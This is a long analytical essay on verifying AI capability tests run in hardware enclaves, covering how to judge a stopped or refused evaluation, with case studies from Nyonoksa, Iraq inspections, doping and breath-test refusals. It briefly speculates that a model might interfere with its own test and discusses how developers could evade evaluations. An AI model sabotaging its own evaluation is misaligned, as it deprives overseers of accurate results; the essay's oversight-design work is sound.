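A neutral adjudicator explaining a stopped run should start with what the enclave recorded before it stopped. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which it can continue. If the enclave signs and encrypts a checkpoint every ten minutes and sends a copy to both companies, the adjudicator can tell how far the run got and that the approved code was still working then. The checkpoints don't cover the minutes between the last one and the stop. Each should carry a serial number, because AMD's protection covers data only while the enclave is using it, and the software must protect anything it stores elsewhere. The checkpoints should also all be the same size and arrive on a fixed schedule, so that neither company can guess the score from them.

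They may be most valuable because they let the run resume on another machine. Birch's faulty processor would then have set the run back by ten minutes, and the companies would have little to dispute.

Power and network records can confirm or contradict a particular explanation for a stop. The building's electricity meter and the logs of neighbouring machines show whether Birch's machine lost power alone or along with the rest of the row. The cloud company's logs should show whether the enclave ended after a command, and from whose account. A blackout confirmed by the grid operator largely clears Birch of suspicion. Normal power does not rule out a processor fault, and no meter records why somebody pressed a switch. The records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, so the companies should have copies sent to a third party as the machines produce them.

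A network failure is easier to check because it shouldn't destroy the result. An enclave that loses only its connection can finish the test and send the score when the connection returns. If Birch blames the network, the adjudicator should ask for the late score.

Planned maintenance is a weaker excuse for stopping a test than it used to be. Swidowski and colleagues describe how cloud companies can move a running TDX enclave to another machine, with a brief pause, while they replace hardware or install updates. If the agreement requires equipment with this feature, the adjudicator can ask why nobody used it. Moving a test that also occupies several GPUs may be harder.

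The machine can be evidence if nobody repairs or restarts it first. An engineer can read its error records and run it under the same load. If the processor fails again, Birch's story becomes much more believable, though the same fault may not have ended the original run. If the processor passes, Birch may still be telling the truth, because some faults appear only at certain temperatures or after many hours. The engineer cannot recover the run from memory because AMD keeps the encryption key where software cannot read it. Birch only rents the machine, so the owner has to agree in advance to take it out of service.

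The timing of a stop can help show whether it was deliberate if Birch knew more at some moments than at others. Suppose a test lasts ten hours and a party could learn something about the score only in the last six minutes. Accidents spread evenly over the test would fall in those six minutes 1% of the time. If half of all deliberate stops fell there, a stop in that window would raise the odds that it was deliberate by a factor of 50. Real accidents are less evenly spread, because programs often fail while starting up or saving their output, so the adjudicator should compare the time of the stop with the times at which other runs failed. Alder can learn little from the timing of the stop after forty minutes, because no part of the score had left the enclave.

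### The record across many runs

A single stop may never be explained, but several form a pattern. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a company that takes four tests a year would have two accidental failures in the same year about once in 10,000 years. For the 64-GPU test in the table, the chance of this happening in a given year is about 4%. If 25 honest developers took that larger test every quarter, one of them would have two failures in a typical year. An adjudicator who investigated only the developer with the worst record would therefore regularly accuse an innocent one.

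Birch's quarterly tests are too few to measure its failure rate, but the adjudicator can add data from other customers who use the same type of machine and from Birch's other work in confidential mode. If Birch's enclaves fail ten times as often during Alder's tests as at other times, chance is a poor explanation. However, a fault in the test software would produce the same pattern, and the comparison cannot show which stops, if any, were deliberate.

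### Running the test again

If a second run produces a score for the same model, Alder no longer needs to investigate why the first run stopped. The companies must agree on the terms for a second run before the first test, when neither knows who will benefit from them.

Alder and Birch should record a fingerprint of Birch's model, so that the second run tests the model Alder asked about. Alder should commit to its tasks in the same way, since it might otherwise pick harder ones after a failure. It can reuse those tasks if nothing left the enclave, but if something may have leaked, it should draw new ones from a pool it fixed at the start. The agreement also needs a deadline, a limit on the number of reruns, and a different machine for each rerun, preferably with a different owner.

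The first completed run should count, whatever its score. Scores vary from run to run, and a party that could discard results would eventually get a good one. Suppose a model over the threshold has a 20% chance of passing by luck with a score under 50. If Birch could see each score and had three attempts, that chance would rise to 49%.

Two failures are much stronger evidence of a deliberate stop than one, provided that an honest party's failures are independent. An honest party whose runs fail 9% of the time would fail twice in a row only 0.8% of the time, and three times 0.07% of the time. A party determined to avoid the test would stop every run. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of a deliberate stop by about eleven.

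That multiplication is wrong if the failures share a cause. The crash in NVIDIA's notes would probably recur at about the same point whenever the same test ran on any machine of that type. The adjudicator can check for a shared cause by running a harmless model of similar size on the same software and machine. If this control run also crashes, suspicion falls on the equipment or the software. If control runs finish while Birch's model keeps failing on machines with different owners, the more likely suspects are Birch and the model itself, which might be interfering with its own test, as Trask and colleagues speculate.

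The machine's operator should not know which run is the control. This secrecy may be imperfect, because AMD's 2020 design did not prevent an operator from inferring what code was running from its memory access patterns.

### The Russian stations after Nyonoksa

A dispute from 2019 involved most of these kinds of evidence. On 8 August, an explosion at Nyonoksa, a weapons test site on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. The CTBTO, which runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network, collects data from 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, including seven in Russia. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), Russia's Defence Ministry operated the Russian stations and also conducted the missile test behind the explosion.

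The first stations stopped sending data two days after the explosion. Only two of the seven were sending data by 13 August (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*), and two more had resumed by 20 August. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive particles. The table compares the outages with the arrival times from that simulation, as given in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

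| Station | Fell silent | Simulated arrival of particles | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Perhaps 15–18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Yes |

Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. Russia would hardly have needed to defend a right to stop if the network had simply failed, but Ryabkov did not say that anyone had switched the stations off. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing the data was "not binding", partly because the treaty is not in force, according to ABC News' *Russia refuses to share data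 on nuclear explosion, alarming monitors*.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for five stations going quiet within days of each other. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by Pollack's colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found this extraordinarily unlikely if the stations failed independently. But Russia had blamed the network, which several stations might share. If each station were independently out of service 5% of the time, at least five of the seven would be out at once about 0.0006% of the time. If those five depended on a single link that was down 5% of the time, they would all be out 5% of the time.

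A shared fault would still have had to silence two stations in European Russia on 10 August and others in Siberia and the far east by 13 August, while sparing two. It would also have had to affect Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo within about a day of the particles' expected arrival. Bilibino doesn't fit this pattern well, because it went silent at least two days before any particles were likely to reach it.

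On 20 August, TASS quoted Zerbo as saying that Bilibino and Peleduy were sending the missing data. He praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". The late data show that the two stations had kept recording, which could have happened whether they lost their connection or an official ordered a pause in transmission and later lifted it. The records from Dubna and Kirov, the stations nearest the explosion, were more revealing.

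In October, Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. His speech, *General Debate Statement* (DiNanno, 2019), did not mention the stations. Ten days later, he told The Washington Times (2019) that Moscow had cut off data from a station near the blast as part of a cover-up. The published interview contains no evidence for that charge.

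The United States also accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reports that a CTBTO spokeswoman said transmission had stopped in 2018 after the stations were tested and certified, and that the parties were still negotiating contracts for the next stage. No one outside the Russian government could offer a similarly ordinary explanation for the Russian outages, because Russia ran the stations and knew why they had stopped.

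Russia's own weather service reported strontium, barium and lanthanum isotopes that, as Pollack notes, confirm the accident involved nuclear fission. The cause of the silence is less certain. The timing and Ryabkov's defence make a deliberate stop more likely, but they do not rule out a network fault.

Even a deliberate stop would not have meant that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon. Pollack suggests Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to hide the design of the missile's engine. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association also thought Russia was probably protecting the missile's technical details, but said this was not a legitimate reason to cut off the data.

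## Judging innocent reasons for refusing

Russia may have silenced its monitoring stations to protect the design of a missile engine. An accuser that has shown a stop was deliberate still has to decide whether a reason like that is genuine and whether it excuses the stop. The United States and Britain had to make this judgment about Iraq for twelve years, and they invaded in 2003 after getting it wrong.

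### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991 to 1998

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA would check that it did so, and sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had verifiably disarmed. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein reasonably assumed that inspectors would make some visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave.

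Saddam Hussein first tried to hide some of the weapons. After inspectors caught Iraq lying, he ordered his officials to destroy the rest in secret in the summer of 1991. They kept no documents that could prove it, as War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* explains, so the inspectors had to work out what Iraq had once owned and how quickly it could rebuild. Iraq's obstruction lasted seven years.

| When | What Iraq did | Likely motive |
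|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Soldiers fired into the air as inspectors chased lorries leaving a military site near Fallujah | Hiding equipment for enriching uranium |
| September 1991 | Guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days | Recovering documents from a real nuclear weapons programme |
| 1991 to 1995 | Officials denied that Iraq had ever made biological weapons | Hiding a past programme and the factory that had served it |
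| 1996 to 1997 | Officers delayed or blocked teams at security and Republican Guard sites | Mainly protecting Saddam |
| Late 1997 | Iraq expelled the American inspectors | Fear of spying, and anger over sanctions |
| August to October 1998 | Iraq suspended inspections, then ended all cooperation with UNSCOM | Pressing for an end to sanctions |

In December 1998 the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

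In the early years of inspections in Iraq, anyone who took obstruction as a sign of concealment was right. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that inspectors discovered most of the biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family dispute. He also told them, truthfully, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his other revelations made this harder to believe.

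### Resolution 1441 and the inference governments drew

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Paragraph 4 defined a "further material breach" as false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully in" carrying out the resolution. The Council would then assess any such breach.

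The second half of that clause makes non-cooperation a separate breach, with no presumption that Iraq had weapons. The word "and" caused a problem, because read literally it meant that a false or incomplete declaration was a breach only if Iraq also failed to cooperate. The United Nations press release on the vote described any false statement or omission as a further breach. An American legal memorandum for the Vice President's counsel, *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), took the same view. It is dated 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration.

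Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. Any government already convinced that Iraq had them would judge the declaration false, and Iraq therefore in breach, without learning anything new. In early 2003 the United States and Britain circulated a draft resolution stating that Iraq had made false statements and failed to cooperate fully. The UN Security Council never voted on it, but CBS News published the text.

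By then Iraq was refusing inspectors very little. They entered one of Saddam's palaces within a week of starting work. The main complaint was that Iraq could not account for its old stocks. Hans Blix, who now led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January that 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for in the records. In February he warned against concluding that missing items still existed. Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, reasoned differently in a newspaper article. She contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had opened its sites and volunteered answers when it gave up its nuclear bombs.

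American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of current Iraqi weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, and that they did not expect to find much because Iraq was skilled at concealment. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule if it treats a failed search as no evidence against the theory. If finding weapons would have raised the estimated probability that Iraq had them, finding none must lower it, though perhaps only slightly when the other side hides things well.

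After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that any weapons still in the country would not be militarily significant. American troops later recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were left over from the 1980s. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam intended to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq was therefore innocent of the main charge in 2003, but there was still good reason not to trust it.

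Scholars disagree about how much this error mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the United States invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the United States invaded to preserve its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect cooperation might not have prevented the war, but it would still have been an error to infer from Iraq's refusals that it had stockpiles.

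### Why a country without weapons obstructed

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting his life. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Organisation, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its officers about the weapons would also have learned about his protection. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed where he slept, which an assassin could have used.

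The captured records support this account. In taped meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman add that almost all the blocked visits were to palaces and security sites. The fear was reasonable, since the bombing in December 1998 hit barracks and headquarters of the forces that guarded Saddam.

If Saddam would have closed the palaces whether or not they held weapons, the closures had a likelihood ratio near 1, and the inspectors could infer almost nothing from them. Some American analysts pointed out at the time that regime security might partly explain the refusals, but senior officials still treated them as evidence of weapons.

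*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a second difficulty. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted by continuing to deny its past programmes, but each new admission also made relief less likely, because it proved that earlier declarations had been false. When Iraq revealed far more in 1995 than it had before, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something else.

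She also found that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, an announcement of a seminar she gave, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In a dictatorship, an official who had spent four years hiding documents could expect punishment for having kept them, and might suspect that the order was a test of loyalty. The inspectors saw a single government, so they naturally attributed each evasion to Saddam.

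Saddam also had little reason to expect a reward. Pauly (2025) argues from captured records in *The Art of Coercion* that the main obstacle to full openness was Baghdad's doubt that sanctions could ever end. American officials had reinforced that doubt. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

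Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical weapons. He told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about revealing weakness to Iran than about the American response. Coe and Vaynman reject this account, citing research that found no evidence for it in the records and a good deal against it. The theory also fits poorly with Iraq's public position. According to War on the Rocks, the government kept insisting that it had no weapons and challenged inspectors to prove otherwise. A leader who wanted Iran to stay worried would probably have denied having weapons less often. Deterring Iran may have played some part, but it does not explain why the obstruction clustered around Saddam's bodyguards.

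### How an unarmed state can gain by refusing

Whatever Saddam's motives were, doubt can protect a weak state. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, set out a game between a big power, A, which has advanced weapons, and a small power, B, which has none at the start. They move in this order:

1. A sends B a tough or a conciliatory message, which commits A to nothing.
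2. B secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The programme may fail, and only B learns whether it has.
3. B admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
4. A decides whether to attack.

B does not know what kind of leader A has. A dove gains nothing by attacking an unarmed B. A hawk attacks even if B is armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed B but leaves an armed one alone. A is also unsure about B's leader, who has a small chance of being "crazy" and likely to share weapons with terrorists.

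The table gives the payoffs when B's leader is normal. A gains g from attacking, but loses c in the attack if B turns out to be armed. A loses w if it leaves an armed B alone. B loses L if attacked, but recovers V if it has weapons to defend itself.

| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets g − c; B gets −L + V | A gets g; B gets −L |
| A does not attack | A gets −w; B gets 0 | Both get 0 |

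Suppose A thinks that B is armed with probability p. Attacking is worth g − pc to A and holding back is worth −pw, so A attacks only if g is greater than p(c − w). If g is 2, c is 8 and w is 1, A attacks when p is below 2/7, or about 29%. An unarmed B is safe from A as long as p is higher than that. If B let the inspectors in, p would fall to zero and A would attack.

Baliga and Sjöström show how B may be able to keep hiding like this. In the unravelling argument it could not do so for long, because an armed B would reveal its weapons to deter attack and A would conclude that anyone still silent was unarmed. But an armed B may fear that if it shows its weapons, A will think its leader is crazy and so have a stronger reason to attack. So in one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side wants to change), B refuses inspectors whether or not it is armed, and A learns nothing from the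 refusal.

The same game has a second equilibrium in which B invites inspectors if it is armed and turns them away if it is not. A refusal then proves that B has no weapons and leaves it exposed to every opportunist, so B always tries to arm. If doubt about whether it is armed can protect B, it may build weapons less often, which makes every kind of leader in A better off if weapons are expensive enough. But if weapons are so expensive that B would not build them even under inspection, A gains nothing by letting B hide whether it is armed.

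In a third equilibrium, messages matter. Hawks and doves send conciliatory ones because inspections would not change what they do and they would rather B did not arm. Only some opportunists demand inspections, so B learns from a demand that it faces a leader who would attack an unarmed country.

This argument assumes that B cannot rely on a promise from A to leave it alone if it is unarmed. If it could, B would lose its reason to refuse. The argument also assumes that B benefits from seeming dangerous. A government might, but Birch would gain little from Alder believing that Birch's model can carry out cyberattacks, so Birch could not plausibly claim that it refused in order to deter Alder.

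*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would strike first if the state looked strong. Staying ambiguous can be the state's best choice, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman's model gives B a different reason to keep inspectors out, one that does not require it to seem armed. Two states bargain over a dispute, and B can secretly try to acquire a weapon. They could agree that B will not arm and that A will offer B better terms in return. B keeps to the deal only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, that requires:

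(chance the weapon works + chance it fails but A notices) × value of the deal to B ≥ chance it works × gain from having it − cost of trying

For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working, a working weapon is worth 100 to B, an attempt costs 1 and the deal is worth 20. The right-hand side is then 9, and the left-hand side reaches 9 only if A notices at least 39% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

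Inspections that reveal that much may also reveal where B keeps its aircraft or how its leader travels. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by using this information to attack than by keeping the deal, so B will not allow more openness than that. This limit is the security requirement. If the most openness that B can safely allow would let A notice only 30% of attempts, no deal is possible, and B refuses adequate inspections even if it has nothing to hide. When inspections reveal nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon is.

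Britain's refusals between the world wars were innocent in this sense. It resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how weak they were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France, which relied on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany, would stop believing that promise if it saw how low Britain's military stocks were.

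When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty instead limited access and used a sensor at a missile plant to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. An accuser that would refuse the same inspection at home has good reason to take the other side's objection seriously.

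### A test for excuses

An innocent reason weakens the inference from refusal to noncompliance only if it would lead a compliant party to refuse. Violators will copy any excuse that has no downside for them, so an adjudicator needs questions that a violator would struggle to answer well.

The adjudicator should first check when Birch gave its reason. If Birch listed the parts of its software it could not expose, and did so before it trained the model, the objection cannot be a response to the model's score. An objection that Birch first raises after its own tests have gone badly deserves much less weight. Iraq's complaints about spying were largely true, but their timing counted against them, because by the time Iraq expelled the Americans in 1997 it had already spent years obstructing inspectors to hide real programmes.

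The reason must also cover everything that the party refused. Saddam's safety explains the closed palaces, but not why Iraq stopped UNSCOM monitoring ordinary factories in 1998. Similarly, the danger at Iran's bombed sites does not explain the missing written reports. The adjudicator should divide a broad refusal into parts and excuse only those that the reason covers. Otherwise Birch could cite one valuable trade secret to withhold a whole model.

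A party with a genuine secret can usually propose another way to settle the doubt, as managed access requires. Suppose a refusal has raised Alder's estimate of a violation from 10% to 22%. Birch then offers a substitute test that catches 70% of violators and never fails a compliant model. Passing it multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.3, which lowers Alder's estimate to about 8%, less than before the refusal. Passing a test that catches hardly any violators would leave the estimate almost unchanged, so Alder should judge an offer by how likely the test is to catch a violator, not by how cooperative the offer sounds.

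Some objections are about who is inspecting, or when. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors to eight presidential sites if diplomats went with them. The inspectors found no banned weapons, though Iraq had largely emptied the buildings first. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than being on loan from governments. This met much of Iraq's complaint about spies, but Iraq still kept the new inspectors out for almost three years. A party that rejects the remedy for its own complaint should no longer be able to use that complaint as an excuse. But the remedy has to address the complaint, and after UNSCOM a state had good reason to doubt that an inspector was neutral just because he represented the UN.

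Delay is the right remedy when the test itself has become dangerous. Anthropic gave that danger as its reason for halting outside cyber evaluations in 2026. The delay should have an end date and some way to preserve the evidence, such as the recorded fingerprint of Birch's model.

Iraq would have done badly on much of this test even though it had no stockpiles. A poor excuse can justify finding that a party broke its duty to cooperate, but it adds to the evidence of hidden weapons only if compliant parties would rarely offer one that poor. A frightened, disorganised government with a history of lying might well offer such an excuse even if it were complying.

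### "Comply first, object afterwards"

Sport has a stricter rule for objections. On the night of 4 September 2018, three testers visited the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang at home to take blood and urine. He gave blood, then noticed one of the testers photographing him and asked for their credentials. He and his advisers decided that two of the three lacked proper authorisation. They argued with the testers for hours, and the lead tester warned him of the consequences. A guard then broke the blood container's casing with a hammer, and the testers left with no sample.

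A panel of the international swimming federation accepted Sun's objection to the paperwork and cleared him. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which banned him for eight years in February 2020. It was his second offence. The judges distinguished questioning the testers' credentials while leaving the sample intact, which he could have done, from making it impossible for anyone to test it. The Swiss supreme court set that ruling aside because one arbitrator had posted offensive remarks about Chinese people. In 2021 a new panel again found Sun in breach and banned him for four years and three months.

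Neither ban depended on a finding that Sun had doped that night. The first panel punished him for a separate breach and let his earlier results stand, partly because tests shortly before and after the visit were negative.

In an earlier swimming case, the court held that athletes should give a sample despite their objections whenever this is physically, hygienically and morally possible, because otherwise they would all find something to object to. The rule does little harm to an honest athlete. Nobody can learn anything from a sealed blood sample until a laboratory opens it, and a tribunal can throw out the result if the testers had no authority. Sun could have let the testers take the sample and still had his objection heard, without losing anything he needed to protect.

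Saddam could not have safely complied first and appealed later, because no tribunal could make a spy forget the layout of a palace. Birch would be in the same position if a test exposed its model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A competitor could copy them in minutes, and a later ruling in Birch's favour would not undo that. The rule also assumes that there is a fair tribunal to appeal to. Sun won a new hearing because a judge was biased, but Iraq had to appeal to a Security Council on which its main adversary held a veto.

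Alder and Birch can still apply the rule to many objections if the enclave works like Sun's sample container. Suppose Birch complains that Alder's tasks go beyond the agreement, or that Alder has already used up its tests for the quarter. The run can still go ahead, with the enclave encrypting the score so that only a neutral adjudicator can release it. If Birch's objection succeeds, the adjudicator destroys the score unread. Birch loses some computing time, but Alder doesn't have to take Birch's reason for refusing on trust.

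Sealing the score does not help if Birch objects that the enclave itself leaks, because a sealed score protects the test result but not the model, and Birch would suffer the harm during the run. Birch should be able to get a ruling before the test starts, within a fixed number of days, from engineers both companies accept. In the meantime Birch should leave the recorded model unchanged, so that Alder can still test it if the engineers find the enclave safe.

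## Setting penalties so that refusing or leaving does not pay

If the engineers find the enclave safe and Birch still refuses, Birch probably expects refusing to do it less harm than taking the test. The agreement can change that comparison because it sets the penalties for failing and for refusing.

### When a violator prefers to refuse

Suppose Birch's model is over the threshold. If Birch permits the test, there is a chance d that the test exposes it and Birch pays the penalty for a violation, S. On average the test costs Birch d × S. If Birch refuses, it pays the penalty for refusing, R, for certain. A violator that cares only about its average loss therefore refuses whenever

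R < d × S

If the fine for an exposed violation is $100 million and the test catches 80% of violators, a violator that takes the test expects to lose $80 million. It will therefore refuse the test if the fine for refusing is $50 million, but take it if the fine for refusing is $90 million.

A violator can refuse the test and pay R, or take it and pay d × S on average, and will prefer whichever is smaller. A harsh penalty for violations therefore achieves little if refusing is cheap. Raising S to $1 billion while R stays at $50 million leaves the cost of a violation at $50 million and gives violators more reason to refuse. If S stays at its original level, raising R above $80 million adds no further deterrence, because violators would then take the test and lose $80 million on average.

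The required penalty is lower if Alder might learn the truth anyway. If spies or whistleblowers would expose 30% of violators that refuse, refusing already costs a violator $30 million on average, so an R of $50 million is enough. If Birch has seen its score and knows it has failed, it compares R with the whole of S, so R must be at least $100 million. The penalty for aborting can be milder if the enclave releases the score to both companies at once, because Birch then can't see the score and abort before Alder sees it.

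### When suspicion alone is enough

Rivals may never agree on a fine, but suspicion itself harms the party that refuses. A suspicious Alder might end joint projects with Birch or persuade its government to block Birch's chip imports. If this harm rises in proportion to suspicion, R equals S times the chance that a refusing party is guilty.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 parties are violators, all 100 refuse, and d is still 0.8. If 2% of the 900 compliant parties also refuse, they add 18 refusals, and by Bayes' rule a refusing party is 85% likely to be guilty. Refusing then costs $85 million, so it does not pay. If 20% of compliant parties refuse, they add 180 refusals and the chance of guilt falls to 36%. Refusing then costs $36 million, less than half the expected cost of taking the test.

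The break-even point is the innocent refusal rate, h, at which the chance of guilt equals d. Writing p for the share of violators:

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)h] = d

h = p(1 − d) ÷ [d(1 − p)] = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8%

The table gives the break-even rate for other starting points and other tests. Above it, refusing pays.

| Chance that the test catches a violator | 1% of parties are violators | 10% | 50% |
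|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 11% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.25% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

The suspicion raised by a refusal deters violators best when they were already suspected. In a routine test of a developer nobody doubts, a violator gains by refusing if compliant developers refuse even one test in 400. Suspicion is also a weaker deterrent when the test is better, because a violator has more to fear from the test and will accept more suspicion to avoid it.

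Below the break-even rate, some violators still refuse. If none did, every refusing party would be innocent, refusing would carry no penalty, and violators would start refusing again. At an innocent refusal rate of 2%, the share of violators who refuse settles at 72%. A refusing party is then 80% likely to be guilty, and a violator expects to lose $80 million whether it refuses or not. Alder gets fewer test results, but violators expect to lose as much as if everyone had taken the test. At an innocent refusal rate of 20%, a violator expects to lose only $36 million.

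The calculation assumes that a pass clears a party completely, even though the test misses one violator in five. This makes little difference. If everyone took the test, about 2% of those that passed would be violators, and that suspicion would add less than $500,000 to a violator's expected loss. The calculation also ignores machine failures and wrongful fails, and assumes that violators know they are violators.

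Two other simplifications matter more. The first ignores what Birch can earn by operating its model while Alder argues about the refusal. R must also cancel those earnings. The second assumes that governments act in proportion to their suspicions, but they often fail to do so, or to act at all. The Security Council, for example, took no action against Syria even after receiving a formal finding.

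### What a fixed penalty costs compliant parties

A drafter who doubts that suspicion will be enough can fix R at $80 million. Compliant parties that refuse will pay it too.

In the example with 1,000 parties, 180 compliant ones had an innocent reason to refuse. If the test would expose a secret worth $120 million at each of them, all 180 will refuse and pay $80 million each, or $14.4 billion in total. If each secret is worth $50 million, they will take the test and lose that amount, which is more than the $36 million they would have lost to suspicion. The agreement's records would then show perfect cooperation but not this loss.

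If a test wrongly fails 2% of compliant models, a compliant company also loses an average of $2 million per test, or $8 million a year on Alder and Birch's quarterly schedule. If the drafter raises S to $500 million to deter violators, the company's expected loss rises to $40 million a year. A developer that has never broken the limit might reasonably decide not to join, and R does not apply to a company that never signed.

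This is an argument for reducing the innocent reasons for refusing before raising the penalty. If managed access let 160 of those 180 parties take a test that protects their secrets, the innocent refusal rate would fall to about 2.2%, and suspicion alone would again be enough.

### Bans for refusing a doping test

Sport punishes athletes about as heavily for refusing a drug test as for failing one. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), the rulebook for most international sports, makes refusal a violation in its own right. The table gives the bans for a first offence by an adult elite athlete.

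| What the athlete does | Standard ban | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests positive for a drug such as an anabolic steroid | Four years | Proof that the use was unintentional brings it to two years, and proof of little or no fault can reduce it further |
| Evades or refuses a test | Four years | Exceptional circumstances can bring it down to two years |
| Fails to give a sample without openly refusing | Four years | Proof that the failure was unintentional brings it to two years |

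If the penalty for refusing a test (R) equals the penalty for failing it (S), an athlete who has doped gains nothing by refusing, however good the test is, and might pass if he takes it. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps refusal as a separate violation. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 10*, part of New Zealand's rules for the new code, requires the commission to prove intent before imposing a four-year ban for some violations, and an athlete who shows that the drug use had nothing to do with sporting performance gets three. Even an athlete who expects to fail the test can therefore face a lighter penalty by taking it than by refusing.

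Few athletes seem to refuse testing. WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report* (2023) lists 935 confirmed violations, 672 from positive tests and 263 from other evidence. At most 263 were refusals, because the second group also includes trafficking, possession and repeated failures to be where the athlete had promised to be. The Sports Examiner's *World Anti-Doping Agency violations reports show rise in 2022* gives 245 cases based on evidence other than positive tests in 2022, and its later article *Doping violations in 2023 rose 20% over '22* gives 1,672 sanctions for that year, so refusals led to at most 15% of sanctions. Laboratories analysed roughly a quarter of a million samples in 2022, so there was at most about one refusal for every thousand samples.

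The equal penalties may explain part of this. But most tested athletes are probably clean and have little to hide in a blood or urine sample. Athletes who dope can also time their doses to pass, which lowers d and makes them less afraid of the test.

### Breath tests in the United States

American states set their own penalties for drivers who refuse a breath test, so their records can be used to compare different penalties in a way that isn't possible under sport's single code. Under "implied consent" laws, anyone who drives has agreed in advance to take a test if the police suspect they are drunk, and drivers who refuse usually lose their licence for a time.

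*Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) gives 2011 refusal rates for 34 jurisdictions. The rates varied very widely, with a mean of 24% and a median of 18%.

| Jurisdiction | Tests requested, 2011 | Refusals, 2011 | Rate in 2011 | Rate in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 8,736 | 110 | 1% | 1% |
| California | 196,665 | 8,022 | 4% | 6% |
| Louisiana | 5,189 | 1,195 | 23% | 39% |
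| Montana | 5,917 | 2,691 | 46% | 16% |
| New Hampshire | 4,214 | 3,047 | 72% | 81% |
| Florida | 26,777 | 21,966 | 82% | 40% |

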